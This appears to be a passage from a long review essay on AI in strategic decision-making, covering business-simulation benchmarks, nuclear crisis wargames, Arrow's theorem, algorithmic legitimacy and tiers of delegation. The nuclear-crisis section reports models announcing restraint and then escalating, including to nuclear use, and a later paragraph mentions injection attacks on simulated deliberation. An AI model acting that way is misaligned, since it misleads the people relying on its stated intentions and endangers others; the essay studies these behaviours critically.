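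The researchers put 21 proprietary and 13 open-source models through the simulation, over hundreds of runs. In each simulated year, a model received the information a student would see and returned 14 numbers with an explanation. The score averages total profit, total revenue, and the new technology's final-year revenue, each scaled from 0 for the worst run in the data to 1 for the best. The researchers compared the models' results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students from five years between 2018 and 2025.

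Scores rose with newer models at first, then fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse than the students. By early 2025, o3-mini (the best of all), o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash were beating the students' average. Leading models from later in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below both the students and the early-2025 models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made good profits from the old battery but invested too little in the new one. In one run, GPT-5 stopped all research on the new technology, citing long lead times and a poor fit with current market demand. Open-source models generally did worse than proprietary ones.

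Whether this was bad strategy depends partly on the objective, which the standard instructions did not specify. Among the students, profit was almost uncorrelated with final revenue from the new technology (−0.07). Two of the three parts of the score measure revenue, so a model that pursued profit would lose marks even if it succeeded. Owners who planned to wind the company up after eight years might well have preferred GPT-5's results.

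Allen and McDonald tested this explanation by telling the models to focus on the emerging technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly, so a wrong guess about the goal cannot fully explain their results. Early dismissals cannot fully explain them either, because GPT-5 and o3 showed the same pattern of high profit and little growth in an easier version without dismissals. o3-mini had been the best strategist in the test but did poorly under the new instruction. It invested heavily in the new technology, sacrificed its core profits and was dismissed much sooner.

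Leakage is harder to exclude here than on Kickstarter, because teaching materials about the simulation are public. When the researchers asked six models how to win at Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed and accurate accounts. The researchers then renamed the company, its technologies and its customers, and rewrote the briefing. None of the six models gave useful advice when asked about the new name. This check is limited because a model that plays the game sees much more than a name, and may recognise a familiar story about an old technology and a new one. But leakage is unlikely to explain the later models' decline, because remembering the solution would have raised their scores. The students also had some advance warning, because their course covered the same dilemma, and a few in the later years may have used ChatGPT despite instructions not to.

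The simulation's fixed rules limit the result more seriously. The same decisions always lead to the same outcome, and patient, well-aimed investment in the supercapacitor succeeds. Many real technologies never reward such investment, so a manager who refuses to fund one is sometimes right. GPT-5 chose badly in a simulation designed to teach the danger of neglecting new technology, but the same caution might do better or worse across the industries a real firm could face. A stronger test would let the new technology succeed in some runs and fail in others, and check whether a model could tell from the early signs which would happen.

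The player also can't redefine the problem. A real manager could sell the supercapacitor division, buy a rival or sign a partnership, but the player's 14 numbers can't express any of these choices. The project's page, *BBB Benchmark*, links to the code, so other researchers can test newer models. Until someone does, the rise and fall of the scores makes it risky to predict whether those models would do better or worse.

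### Advisers who disagree

Chief executives usually have to weigh conflicting advice from people who know different things. The finance director may want to save cash, for example, while the head of marketing sees an opportunity that will soon close. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model handles this situation. The model plays a chief executive who hears conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing. It must then propose how much money to move between business units and explain how it reconciled the advice.

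A program then marks each plan by fixed rules. It checks whether the plan addresses the advisers' different concerns, makes a shift whose size suits the company's condition, takes earlier decisions into account, and is feasible. Quite different plans can earn good marks. The five models tested had overall scores from 63.87 (Nemotron-9B) to 73.86 (Gemma-4-27B). All of them did best on feasibility, scoring between 79 and 93, and could usually produce a budget that added up. They did worst on the size of the shift, scoring between 58 and 70.

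The paper dates from June 2026 and describes its models as frontier systems, but most are small or old. Each model also attempted each of the 13 scenarios only once, so some of the detailed results are hard to trust. Qwen-Plus scored higher on the scenarios with the sharpest conflicts (86.57) than on the easy ones (60.26), and Nemotron-9B showed the same odd pattern. Dai and colleagues suggest that extreme conflicts may give clearer signals, but with so few scenarios of each kind and one attempt at each, chance could also explain the pattern.

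They also report that models which engage more with conflicting advice act less decisively. The average scores don't clearly show this trade-off, since the two models that scored highest for integrating advice also scored highest for boldness. But the boldness scores measure whether the boldness suited the situation, so models that engage more with conflicting advice may still make smaller shifts.

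The marking rules reflect a particular view of good management. The case for bold reallocation draws on a McKinsey analysis of 1,600 firms, in which companies that moved more than half of their capital spending between units over a decade created more value. This is a correlation, and successful firms may have had more freedom to move money. The disagreement is also limited, because in the current version one model works through the advisers' views and the final decision in a single pass. No finance director argues back, goes to the board or resigns, so Evans's point about the value of conflict inside an organisation has not yet been tested.

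### Simulated nuclear crises

Unlike Back Bay Battery, crisis simulations include a live rival trying to outguess the player, or at least a model playing one. In a 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to the summary in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, responded strongly to how the scenario was framed, and failed to take proper account of differences between opponents. Those models are now old, but the study compared them with humans, which Payne's own tournament did not do.

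Payne, who works at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced its intended action, and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about it.

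Nine games had no explicit deadline and twelve did. Excluding games that models played against themselves, the results differed sharply between the two groups.

| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses | 8 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 6 wins, 6 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses | 4 wins, 8 losses |

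Claude matched its announcements 84% of the time when little was at stake, but once a crisis turned nuclear it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini matched its announcements only half the time and was hard for the others to predict. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 generally announced restraint and practised it, and its opponents took advantage. With a deadline, its median peak escalation per game rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 marks the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 marks all-out nuclear war. In one game against Gemini, it showed restraint for 18 turns. On turn 19, just after Gemini had forecast a conventional attack, GPT-5.2 chose a wave of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war.

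The deadlines were part of the scenarios, however, so games with a deadline also had different stories and stakes. Payne acknowledges this, but argues that time pressure is the likelier cause because the models behaved consistently across scenarios. That is plausible, but running the same scenario with and without a deadline would settle the question, and GPT-5.2's four games without a deadline are too few to support a firm conclusion. Whatever the cause, a model that looks cautious in one exercise may not stay cautious in another.

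At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's chosen actions to that level. No model picked any of the eight conciliatory options, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

These figures are a limited measure of good strategy because the game counted a knockout or a better final position as a win. Claude won every game without a deadline by out-escalating its opponents, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games overall, which few governments would call success. The prompts also encouraged escalation by giving one leader a reputation for unpredictability and, in at least one scenario, warning that the opportunity might not come again. Some of what Payne calls the models'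 strategic personalities may therefore reflect the roles he assigned them. Because no humans played the same game, the results can't show whether officers or diplomats would have behaved better under those rules.

Language models were also weak at predicting opponents in a far simpler contest, the Colonel Blotto tournament reported in *Not Yet* (2026). Each player divided 100 units among nine equal battlefields and won those where they put more than their opponent. People did better than the models. Their rules of thumb fitted what other players actually did, though people were not especially good at adapting to particular opponents. The models' entries bunched around a few obvious numbers. The paper acknowledges that other models or prompts might do better.

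### The same question, five times

With seven scenarios and six possible pairings, most combinations in Payne's tournament came up once or not at all, and a single game can't show how often a rerun would end the same way. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The researchers put real countries in the decision-maker's place and asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. The models made one choice from a short list for each question and no opponent replied, so the study did not replicate Payne's work.

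In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of questions, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. An official who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be different. Consistency did not guarantee caution, since Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

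Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1. The Kickstarter tournament used 0.5 where the model allowed it, and the test of chief executives used 0.2. A low setting makes answers more repeatable but not better, and it can hide how close a model came to choosing another option. Repeated runs at a higher setting show a decision-maker where a model's answer is unstable.

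Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its crisis answers, whereas Payne found it in nearly every game. Part of the difference arises because the first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole games. A player who chose nuclear use 2% of the time, independently on each move, would still use it at least once in more than half of all 40-move games. In a real game the moves are not independent, since escalation by one side makes escalation by the other more likely. A low rate in single questions is therefore weak evidence that nuclear use would be unlikely in a long crisis.

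The models' answers varied widely with the country they were advising. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed the share by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the gap between countries a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the variation may be appropriate. They had no correct answers or human answers for comparison, so the benchmark can show that models differ and answer inconsistently, but not which of them advises well.

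It also shows how much a list of options can leave out. The researchers repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. In arms control, where the original options were to cooperate or not, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 answers proposed cooperating on conditions, as negotiators commonly do.

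## Whether facts and forecasts alone can settle a strategy

Suppose a later system had none of the weaknesses those tests exposed, so that it answered the same way every time, overlooked no option and always forecast correctly. A board that relied on it would still have to decide what it wanted to achieve. The system might forecast that one programme will prevent more harm this year and that another will prevent more in twenty years. The board could not determine which programme to fund from those forecasts alone, even if they were complete and correct.

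An option is only better or worse by some standard. If an organisation has a single measurable aim, that aim is the standard, and a good forecast is nearly enough to choose between options. But strategies usually serve several aims that compete for the same money, so somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for another. That judgement is part of the objective, and a forecast of results doesn't include it. In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) gives examples from government. Saving a wilderness may put miners and timber workers out of work, and the young may have to pay for benefits to the old. He writes that for such trade-offs, empirical evidence is "important and necessary, but it is never sufficient".

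Facts can still rule options out. If one programme does worse than another on every aim, nobody who holds those aims should choose it, however they weight them. Choosing among the remaining options is harder because the answer can depend on the weights.

### Three programmes and one budget

In a hypothetical case, a public AI institute can afford one new programme. Programme A would evaluate AI models before release, B would respond to incidents, and C would write technical standards. The forecasts are exact, and the staff have turned them into scores out of ten, where higher is always better.

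| Programme | Present harm | Long-term risk | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: model evaluation | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| B: incident response | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| C: standards | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Each programme is best at something, so the facts alone don't rule any of them out. Each of the institute's three board members gives a weight of 0.6 to one aim and 0.2 to each of the others. The member then multiplies a programme's score on each aim by that aim's weight and adds the results to get a total. For the member most worried about long-term risk, programme A's total is 0.2 × 3 + 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8.

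| Member's main concern | A | B | C | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term risk | 6.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | A, C, B |
| Present harm | 4.4 | 7.2 | 5.6 | B, C, A |
| Public trust | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 | C, B, A |

The members accept every number in the first table and still choose three different programmes. A more accurate forecast can't help them settle on one, because they already agree about what will happen.

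Analysis can narrow the disagreement, though. B is 4 points ahead of C on present harm and 2 points behind it on each of the other aims, so B beats C exactly when present harm carries more than a third of the total weight. Members choosing between those two programmes only have to agree on whether present harm deserves more than that.

The scores contain judgements too. The system can predict how many incidents B will prevent, but a person decided to score that number as a 9. A may get its 9 for protecting people who are not yet born, and no measurement shows how much their safety should count relative to that of people alive now.

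### Combining three sets of objectives

The board could vote, but the result would depend on the method. If each member names a first choice, every programme gets one vote. If the members vote on the programmes two at a time, C beats both A and B by two votes to one. If they average their weights instead of voting, each aim gets a third of the weight, A scores 5.3, and B and C tie at 6.0. All three methods are reasonable, but only pairwise voting produces a winner. The board therefore has to choose a method as well as a programme, and the forecasts don't settle either choice.

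The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this difficulty is general. His theorem concerns procedures that take each person's ranking of the options and produce a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* gives four conditions that one might want such a procedure to meet, and an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also lists Social Ordering:

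- Unrestricted Domain: the procedure can handle any coherent set of individual rankings.
- Social Ordering: the result is always a ranking, never a circle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-Dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the group must always follow.
- Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives: the group's comparison of two options depends only on how the members compare those two.

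With at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, no procedure meets all five.

Better information can make the board's problem harder by causing its voting procedure to fail. Suppose a corrected forecast raises A's score on present harm in the example from 3 to 6. The member most concerned with present harm now prefers A (6.2) to C (5.6), and the other two members keep their old rankings. In pairwise votes, A now beats C, C beats B, and B beats A. This cycle violates Social Ordering.

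The Borda rule avoids the circle by giving an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a third. Before the correction, C ranked first with 4 points, followed by B with 3 and A with 2. After it, all three tied with 3 points. The rule no longer ranks C above B, even though no member changed how they rank B against C, so it violates Independence.

The theorem does not prove that every board will run into trouble. With the original scores, the programmes fit on a line in the order A, C, B, and each member likes a programme less the further it lies from their favourite. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Duncan Black showed that when an odd number of voters have such preferences, pairwise majority voting always gives a proper ranking. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that, as a result, no such line fits the circular pattern.

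The theorem also does not cover methods that use more than rankings. One such method is to average the members' weights, which takes account of how strongly each member cares about each aim. But averaging assumes that a weight of 0.6 means the same thing from every member, and it gives members a reason to exaggerate.

The theorem also gives no reason to let a machine decide, because a system that combines the members' rankings faces the same limit as a person doing so. A system that ignored the rankings could overrule a unanimous board. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a "possibilist" interpretation of the field, promoted by the economist Amartya Sen, in which the useful work is finding out which rules remain available and what each one gives up. The practical lesson for the institute is to distrust any claim that a system has calculated what "the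 board" wants if the claim doesn't specify which rule the system used.

### Whether wiser rulers should decide

The institute spends public money, and someone might argue that a party wiser than its board should set the weights. Dahl calls this idea guardianship, after the guardians in Plato's *Republic*, expert rulers who know the public good better than other citizens do and devote themselves to it. In an essay drawn from his book on controlling nuclear weapons, Dahl writes that guardians would need moral knowledge, the virtue to pursue the public good, and knowledge of how to achieve it. A perfect forecaster would have only the knowledge of how to achieve it.

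Defenders of guardianship often compare rulers with doctors and pilots. Dahl replies that a patient who listens to a doctor keeps the power to refuse treatment, whereas a state enforces its decisions, with prison if necessary. Letting experts make subordinate decisions is therefore very different from giving them final control over major ones. He also expects power to corrupt guardians within a few years or generations. He asks who would choose the first guardians, who would choose their successors, and how anyone would remove bad ones.

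Dahl concludes that no *persons* are so clearly better qualified than others that they should have complete and final authority, but a machine might one day be far better qualified than anyone, at least about how to achieve a given goal, and it would have no family to favor. The people who train, own and update it would still have interests of their own, and controlling it would give them the kind of power that worried Dahl. His practical questions apply almost unchanged, since somebody has to select the system, approve each new version and be able to switch it off.

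Some critics reject Dahl's argument even for human rulers. Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, disputes Dahl's claims that the people are as competent as any elite on moral questions and that an elite free of popular control would not act on what it knew. Shaveko concludes that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of, and questions universal suffrage on that ground. Few readers will want to go that far, but the criticism shows that much of Dahl's case depends on factual claims about how able and honest rulers are, and a good enough automated system could change those facts.

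The philosopher David Estlund considers the common view that people have a right not to live under laws that others impose on them without an equal say, even if those others know better what the law should be. He compares this with paternalism, where stopping an adult from making a choice is generally wrong even if the choice is a mistake. If there is such a right, proof that a system sets better weights than the board would not be enough to justify letting the system rule.

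These arguments are about states and apply only partly to companies. The retailer's shareholders can sell their shares, and its customers can shop elsewhere. The institute falls between a state and a company because it has no power to imprison anyone, but taxpayers can't stop paying for it.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

The legal philosopher John Danaher raises a different objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). By algocracy he means a system of government in which algorithms gather and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can participate in them and understand them. Because growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding, he concludes that it threatens legitimacy even if the results are good.

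Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts goods wherever there is shelf space. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without directions from the software. He thinks that knowing only the general purpose isn't enough when a government uses force against its citizens, and that people should be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision.

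Danaher accepts that algorithms can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and he looks for ways to keep people involved rather than concluding that governments should give algorithms up. One way is human review, but reviewers may be unable to understand the system, and if only specialists can, the public ends up depending on them. Another is to give every citizen an AI assistant. But in the human-computer chess teams he cites, strong players could be a handicap because they overruled the computer too readily. Similarly, an assistant might work best for citizens who defer to it, but they would hardly be participating. He doubts that any of these remedies is enough alone, though some combination might be.

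His critics question how much understanding legitimacy needs. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, considers what voters and policymakers can be expected to know and argues that governments still seem to have good reasons to rely on algorithmic support. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that human rulers who hide their reasons rule illegitimately because they violate duties they owe to the public, not because opacity is wrong in itself. Algorithms do not seem to have such duties, so Volkov thinks opponents of algocracy need a new argument. One possible answer is that the officials who adopt an algorithm still have those duties.

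In strategy, opacity matters more in the weights given to different aims than in the forecasts. The institute's directors already rely on forecasts they could not reproduce, as a minister relies on an economist's model, but they can test at least the short-term ones against results. No later result will show whether 0.6 was the right weight for present harm. Binns argues that, since reasonable people disagree about values, those who use algorithmic decisions should be able to justify them by principles that citizens share. A board can do this if it knows which aims it put first and why, even if nobody can trace every calculation behind the forecasts.

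### Who answers for a bad result

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), described another problem with handing decisions to machines. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that if a machine keeps learning, neither can fairly be blamed for its behaviour, because they cannot foresee or control it. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible in the traditional sense.

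The argument is stronger for a machine that acts by itself than for one that proposes a strategy. If a system recommends programme C and the board funds it, the members may not know how the system reached its answer, but they know what they approved and had time to refuse it. Strategic decisions are usually few and slow enough for a person to read each one before it takes effect. The gap is more serious where a system makes thousands of small choices that add up to a strategy, like the retailer's daily prices.

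A person can be at fault without foreseeing as much as Matthias suggests. A director who lets an unpredictable system set prices can foresee that it will be unpredictable, and can be at fault for using it without limits. Blame is also only one part of responsibility. A board can owe the public an explanation and a remedy for a result that was nobody's fault, and an institution can assign that duty before anything goes wrong. The assignment is fair only if the person who receives it has real power to stop the system, because otherwise they are just there to take the blame.

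### Learning objectives from people

The most serious challenge to all these arguments accepts that a strategy needs objectives but proposes that a system learn them. It could study what people say and do, or simulate how they would deliberate, and then choose as they would. Ordinary representation is a rough version of this. The institute's three members are supposed to represent millions of citizens they have never met, and a system might learn much more about those citizens than the members can.

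Inferring values from behaviour is hard because one action can serve several values. A board that has always funded incident response may care most about present harm, or it may value the press coverage. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) lists this ambiguity among the obstacles to measuring values, along with conflicts between one person's values.

AI companies already collect preferences on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The company then trains the language model to earn high scores. The usual method assumes that the gap between two scores determines how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice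 Perspectives* that, when people disagree, a reward model with unlimited comparisons and complete freedom to score each answer separately follows the Borda rule, ranking answers by how often each would beat a randomly chosen alternative. This happens because the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted rate of winning equal its actual rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted rate.

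So a system that learns from feedback already has a rule for settling disagreements, perhaps without anyone at the company noticing. The Borda rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Adding near-copies of an option can also change its result, and language models produce many near-copies. In the circular version of the institute's vote, each programme wins half of its comparisons. If the staff add a second standards programme almost identical to C, A takes the lead without any member changing their mind. A's share rises to 56% and B's falls to 44%, because A beats standards programmes and B loses to them.

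Designers can make the choice of rule openly instead. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) presents methods that maximise total welfare subject to limits, such as a cap on the harm to any person or group, and applies them to real preferences about matters such as kidney allocation. The methods work only if each person's preferences can be expressed as weights on fixed features, as the board members' can. Designers can use them to calculate how much a given cap would reduce everyone else's welfare, but somebody still has to decide whether to have a cap and how high to set it.

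Simulated deliberation goes further, because people may change their views when they hear others. The Habermas Machine automates the mediator but keeps human participants. It drafts statements that a group might agree on, and in a large British study participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators. But they still had to read, write and return for further rounds. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) presents a public website that removes this burden. An AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, then writes opinions and ranks proposed statements in the user's absence. The user can correct any of it later.

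By the time of the report, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. The researchers measured how similar in content the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents opened with the same phrase about technical safety governance. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's default position on a topic was replacing the user's view.

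That is a plausible reading, though the comparison includes only 33 interview-based opinions, and people who complete an interview may differ from those who don't. Similarity is also an indirect measure. A better test would ask users for their views on the topic before they see what their agent wrote, then compare the two. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) comes closer to this by checking whether digital twins (models of individual people) can predict Brazilian citizens' preferences on proposals they had not yet evaluated. It also examines attacks in which someone slips instructions into the conversation to push simulated deliberation towards a chosen result.

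Better models may reduce all these faults, but they would not settle whether a correct prediction of someone's view can replace their decision. If an opinion poll could predict an election result exactly, most people would still want the election. Voting gives them a chance to reconsider, makes the result their own act, and lets them remove a government that has ignored the polls. Similarly, a simulation of the institute's board could give members excellent evidence of what they would conclude after a month of discussion, but that conclusion becomes their decision only when they adopt it.

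### Biased boards and existing delegation

Defenders of machine decisions can fairly point out that the alternative is board members who protect their own departments, misread evidence and favour people like themselves. Danaher reports Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities by limiting officials' discretion, and that privileged groups may oppose it partly because human bias works in their favour. Danaher does not endorse this, because designers can build their own biases into a system, but he thinks careful design might reduce bias. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) also mentions evidence that algorithms may make better bail decisions than biased or inattentive judges.

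This is a strong case for using systems to forecast and to check people's reasoning, but a weaker one for letting them set objectives. If a judge misestimates the chance that a defendant will flee, a formula can correct the error because it concerns a fact. A board member who puts too much weight on their own department's concerns has not made a factual error. Correcting the weight means choosing a better one, and whoever chooses it may be just as self-interested as the board.

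Governments already let rules and experts decide a great deal. Many raise pensions each year by a formula based on prices or wages, which applies an objective legislators have already set. Central banks are a harder case for anyone who wants elected politicians to set every objective. The British government gives the Bank of England an inflation target, and the Bank seems to choose only the means when it sets interest rates to meet it. But the US Congress tells the Federal Reserve to pursue both maximum employment and stable prices without saying how to weigh them. When the two conflict, unelected officials decide how many jobs to risk for lower inflation.

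Democracies sometimes delegate part of an objective, but they keep ways of taking it back. Legislators can question a central bank's governor in public and rewrite the bank's mandate, and the law restricts expert agencies even where they know more than legislators and courts. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares AI with human experts on this point and warns that AI can make public decisions harder to question. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) adds that a government can become so dependent on a system that later citizens, who never agreed to it, can't easily reverse the decision to use it. A ministry could become just as dependent on a human agency, but the agency's staff can at least follow a new mandate the day after it passes.

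### What better systems would change

Several of these objections concern faults in current systems. Future systems may infer people's values more accurately, represent unusual views without oversimplifying them, resist manipulation and give explanations that outsiders can check. Each advance would weaken the objections that depend on error or opacity. It would also weaken Dahl's doubts about whether anyone is competent enough to rule, though his worry about corruption would then apply to whoever controlled the system.

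A better system would not remove the conflict between aims. The institute's forecasts were perfect from the start, and its members still disagreed. A better system could show them exactly what they would give up under each programme and find compromises they had missed, but if no option is best on every aim, somebody's priority has to give way. Arrow's theorem will also hold however capable the system is. Greater reliability would not make the system answerable to the public, so people would still have to arrange who explains its decisions and who can reverse them.

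Whether the objection from authority holds depends on what makes a decision legitimate. Danaher distinguishes people who judge a procedure only by its results from people who also care how it treats those it affects, and places himself in the second group. For someone who cares only about results, a system that produced better ones for long enough would earn the right to set objectives, provided people agreed on what counts as better. No record of good results would be enough for someone who thinks citizens are entitled to an equal say, although the citizens could still choose to give the system a larger role.

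## How to decide which parts of strategy to hand to a system

A board that wants to give a system a larger role, and has the right to do so, must still choose which work to hand over. No single answer fits all of strategy, because strategy includes both reading that a junior analyst could do and commitments that only a board can make. The board can list the tasks within the strategy, test each one separately, and give the system no more discretion over a task than the test supports.

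The steps of strategy-making, from framing the problem to revising the plan, provide a starting list, but most need dividing further. "Forecasting results", for example, could mean predicting next month's sales or a rival's behaviour in five years. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests that if the result of a task would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, whoever delegates it should keep splitting it until each piece can be checked with an available method.

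The three work at Google DeepMind and are thinking mainly of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision and can pass work to one another. Their rule for splitting work suits programming, where an automatic test can accept or reject each piece. In strategy, splitting leaves a part that can't be checked. A board considering whether to close a division can break the decision into redundancy costs, contracts to end and work to reassign, and staff can check each estimate, but no check will show whether the closure is worthwhile. Splitting the decision is still useful because it shows which part people have to keep.

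### Four conditions for delegating a task

Csaszar and colleagues expect four conditions to govern how quickly organisations delegate strategic work. As questions about a single task, they are:

1. Can someone score the decisions credibly and repeatedly?
2. Can the organisation contain a mistake or reverse it?
3. Can it state what a good result is without inviting the system to game the statement?
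4. Can it assign responsibility and audit what the system did?

A monthly sales forecast is easy to score, unlike a decision to enter a new region. An organisation can make such decisions easier to score by building simulations and audits that give credible evidence sooner. Csaszar and colleagues think the lack of these checks limits delegation as much as any weakness in the models.

A budget cap, a rule or the ability to change course can limit the damage from a bad decision. Tomašev and colleagues want tighter control over sending an email than over drafting it, because sending can't be undone. Some decisions can be formally reversed without undoing their effects. A retailer can reopen a shop that it closed last year, but the experienced staff will have found other jobs.

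Stating the objective is hard because a measure tends to become unreliable once people or systems aim at it. If a public AI institute scored its work by the number of models it evaluated, it would soon do many quick evaluations instead of fewer thorough ones.

Accountability means naming a person who can explain the decisions and stop them. This gets difficult when one system passes work to another, which passes part of it to a third. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", fixed points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or halt and ask a person for new authorization. In practice, the liability would have to fall on the company that runs the agent.

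According to Csaszar and colleagues, any task could in theory reach any level of delegation if it met all four conditions. Easily meeting three does not make up for failing the fourth. They offer the conditions mainly as a prediction of where delegation will grow, and they based it on argument rather than a study of organisations that had delegated. Using the conditions to decide where delegation *should* grow goes further than they did, but it is sensible because each condition guards against an obvious way for delegation to go wrong. However, the list leaves out legitimacy, so a ministry could meet all four conditions and still have no right to hand the decision over.

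### Four tiers of delegation

The amount of discretion rises in four tiers, which Csaszar and colleagues compare to the career of a human strategist.

| Tier | Comparable job | What the system does | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational support | Analyst | Scans, sorts and summarises | Light, since people make every decision |
| Recommender | Associate | Proposes options, scenarios and arguments within a frame that people set | Moderate, since people still decide and answer for the result |
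| Bounded operator | Unit manager | Makes recurring decisions under explicit limits | Formal audits and rules for passing cases to a person |
| Strategic executive | Chief executive | Proposes or carries out major moves, such as mergers | Intensive, with settled rules on authority and liability |

The largest step is from recommender to bounded operator, because that is when the system first holds a decision right. Before anyone appoints a system as a strategic executive, Csaszar and colleagues want stress tests, clear liability rules, and a scorecard that shows the board the system's biases and how much risk it tends to take.

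The label "recommender" is too broad to define a system's role, because it covers both a system that lists five options and one that picks one of them. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions made with language models and found 17 distinct patterns for dividing roles between person and model. In its tests on real medical diagnostic cases, changing the pattern could change both the model's output and the decision. Corporate strategy is very different from medicine, but an organisation should still write down the exact role it is giving a system and test the system in that role, since doing so takes little effort.

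### Why difficulty of reasoning is a separate question

The four levels of causal reasoning that Csaszar and colleagues distinguish extend a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They run from projecting a trend, through familiar and then untried actions, to inventing a new arrangement:

- Analytic–predictive: a firm can hire more staff because it forecasts growth, without knowing what causes the growth.
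- Intervention-oriented: the delivery company DoorDash might notice that customers with discount coupons buy more and send coupons to everyone. A closer analysis would find that coupons change the behaviour of only some customers, so a targeted campaign is enough.
- Counterfactual–extrapolative: Apple had succeeded with its own chips in phones and reasoned that the same approach would improve its laptops.
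- Model-generative: Sam Walton built Walmart around a geographical pattern of shops that solved a supply problem, and no existing data could have shown that it would work.

A system that does more complex reasoning need not be given more discretion. A pricing system that does little more than predict can have real authority, because a price floor limits the damage from its mistakes. A system that invents new business models may need no authority at all if a board reviews its ideas and rejects most of them.

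Csaszar and colleagues keep the two scales separate because they rest on different assumptions. The reasoning scale is based on the idea that better causal thinking leads to better strategy, and the delegation scale on the idea that organisations will trust a system's measured performance however the system achieves it. The history of AI partly supports the second assumption. Fred Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech recognition laboratory, reportedly joked that the recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist, because learning from data was outperforming rules written by experts. But speech recognition can be checked against a transcript, and strategy has no equivalent. Conditions also change and competitors react, so a strategy system that succeeds without causal reasoning may fail when the pattern it relied on no longer holds.

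Knowing the level of reasoning still helps an organisation decide what to check. Csaszar and colleagues describe a study in which Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam compared how well people and eight language models found analogies for business problems. People often missed good analogies but seldom misapplied one, while the models rarely missed a good analogy but often added others that sounded coherent and did not fit. This suggests letting a system propose analogies and having people reject the bad ones.

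### Four tasks at one institute

Suppose the public AI institute has grown and now splits its £30 million annual budget equally among three divisions, for model evaluation, incident response and standards. It is considering using an automated system for four tasks. The figures in this example are invented, and another institute might reasonably choose different ones.

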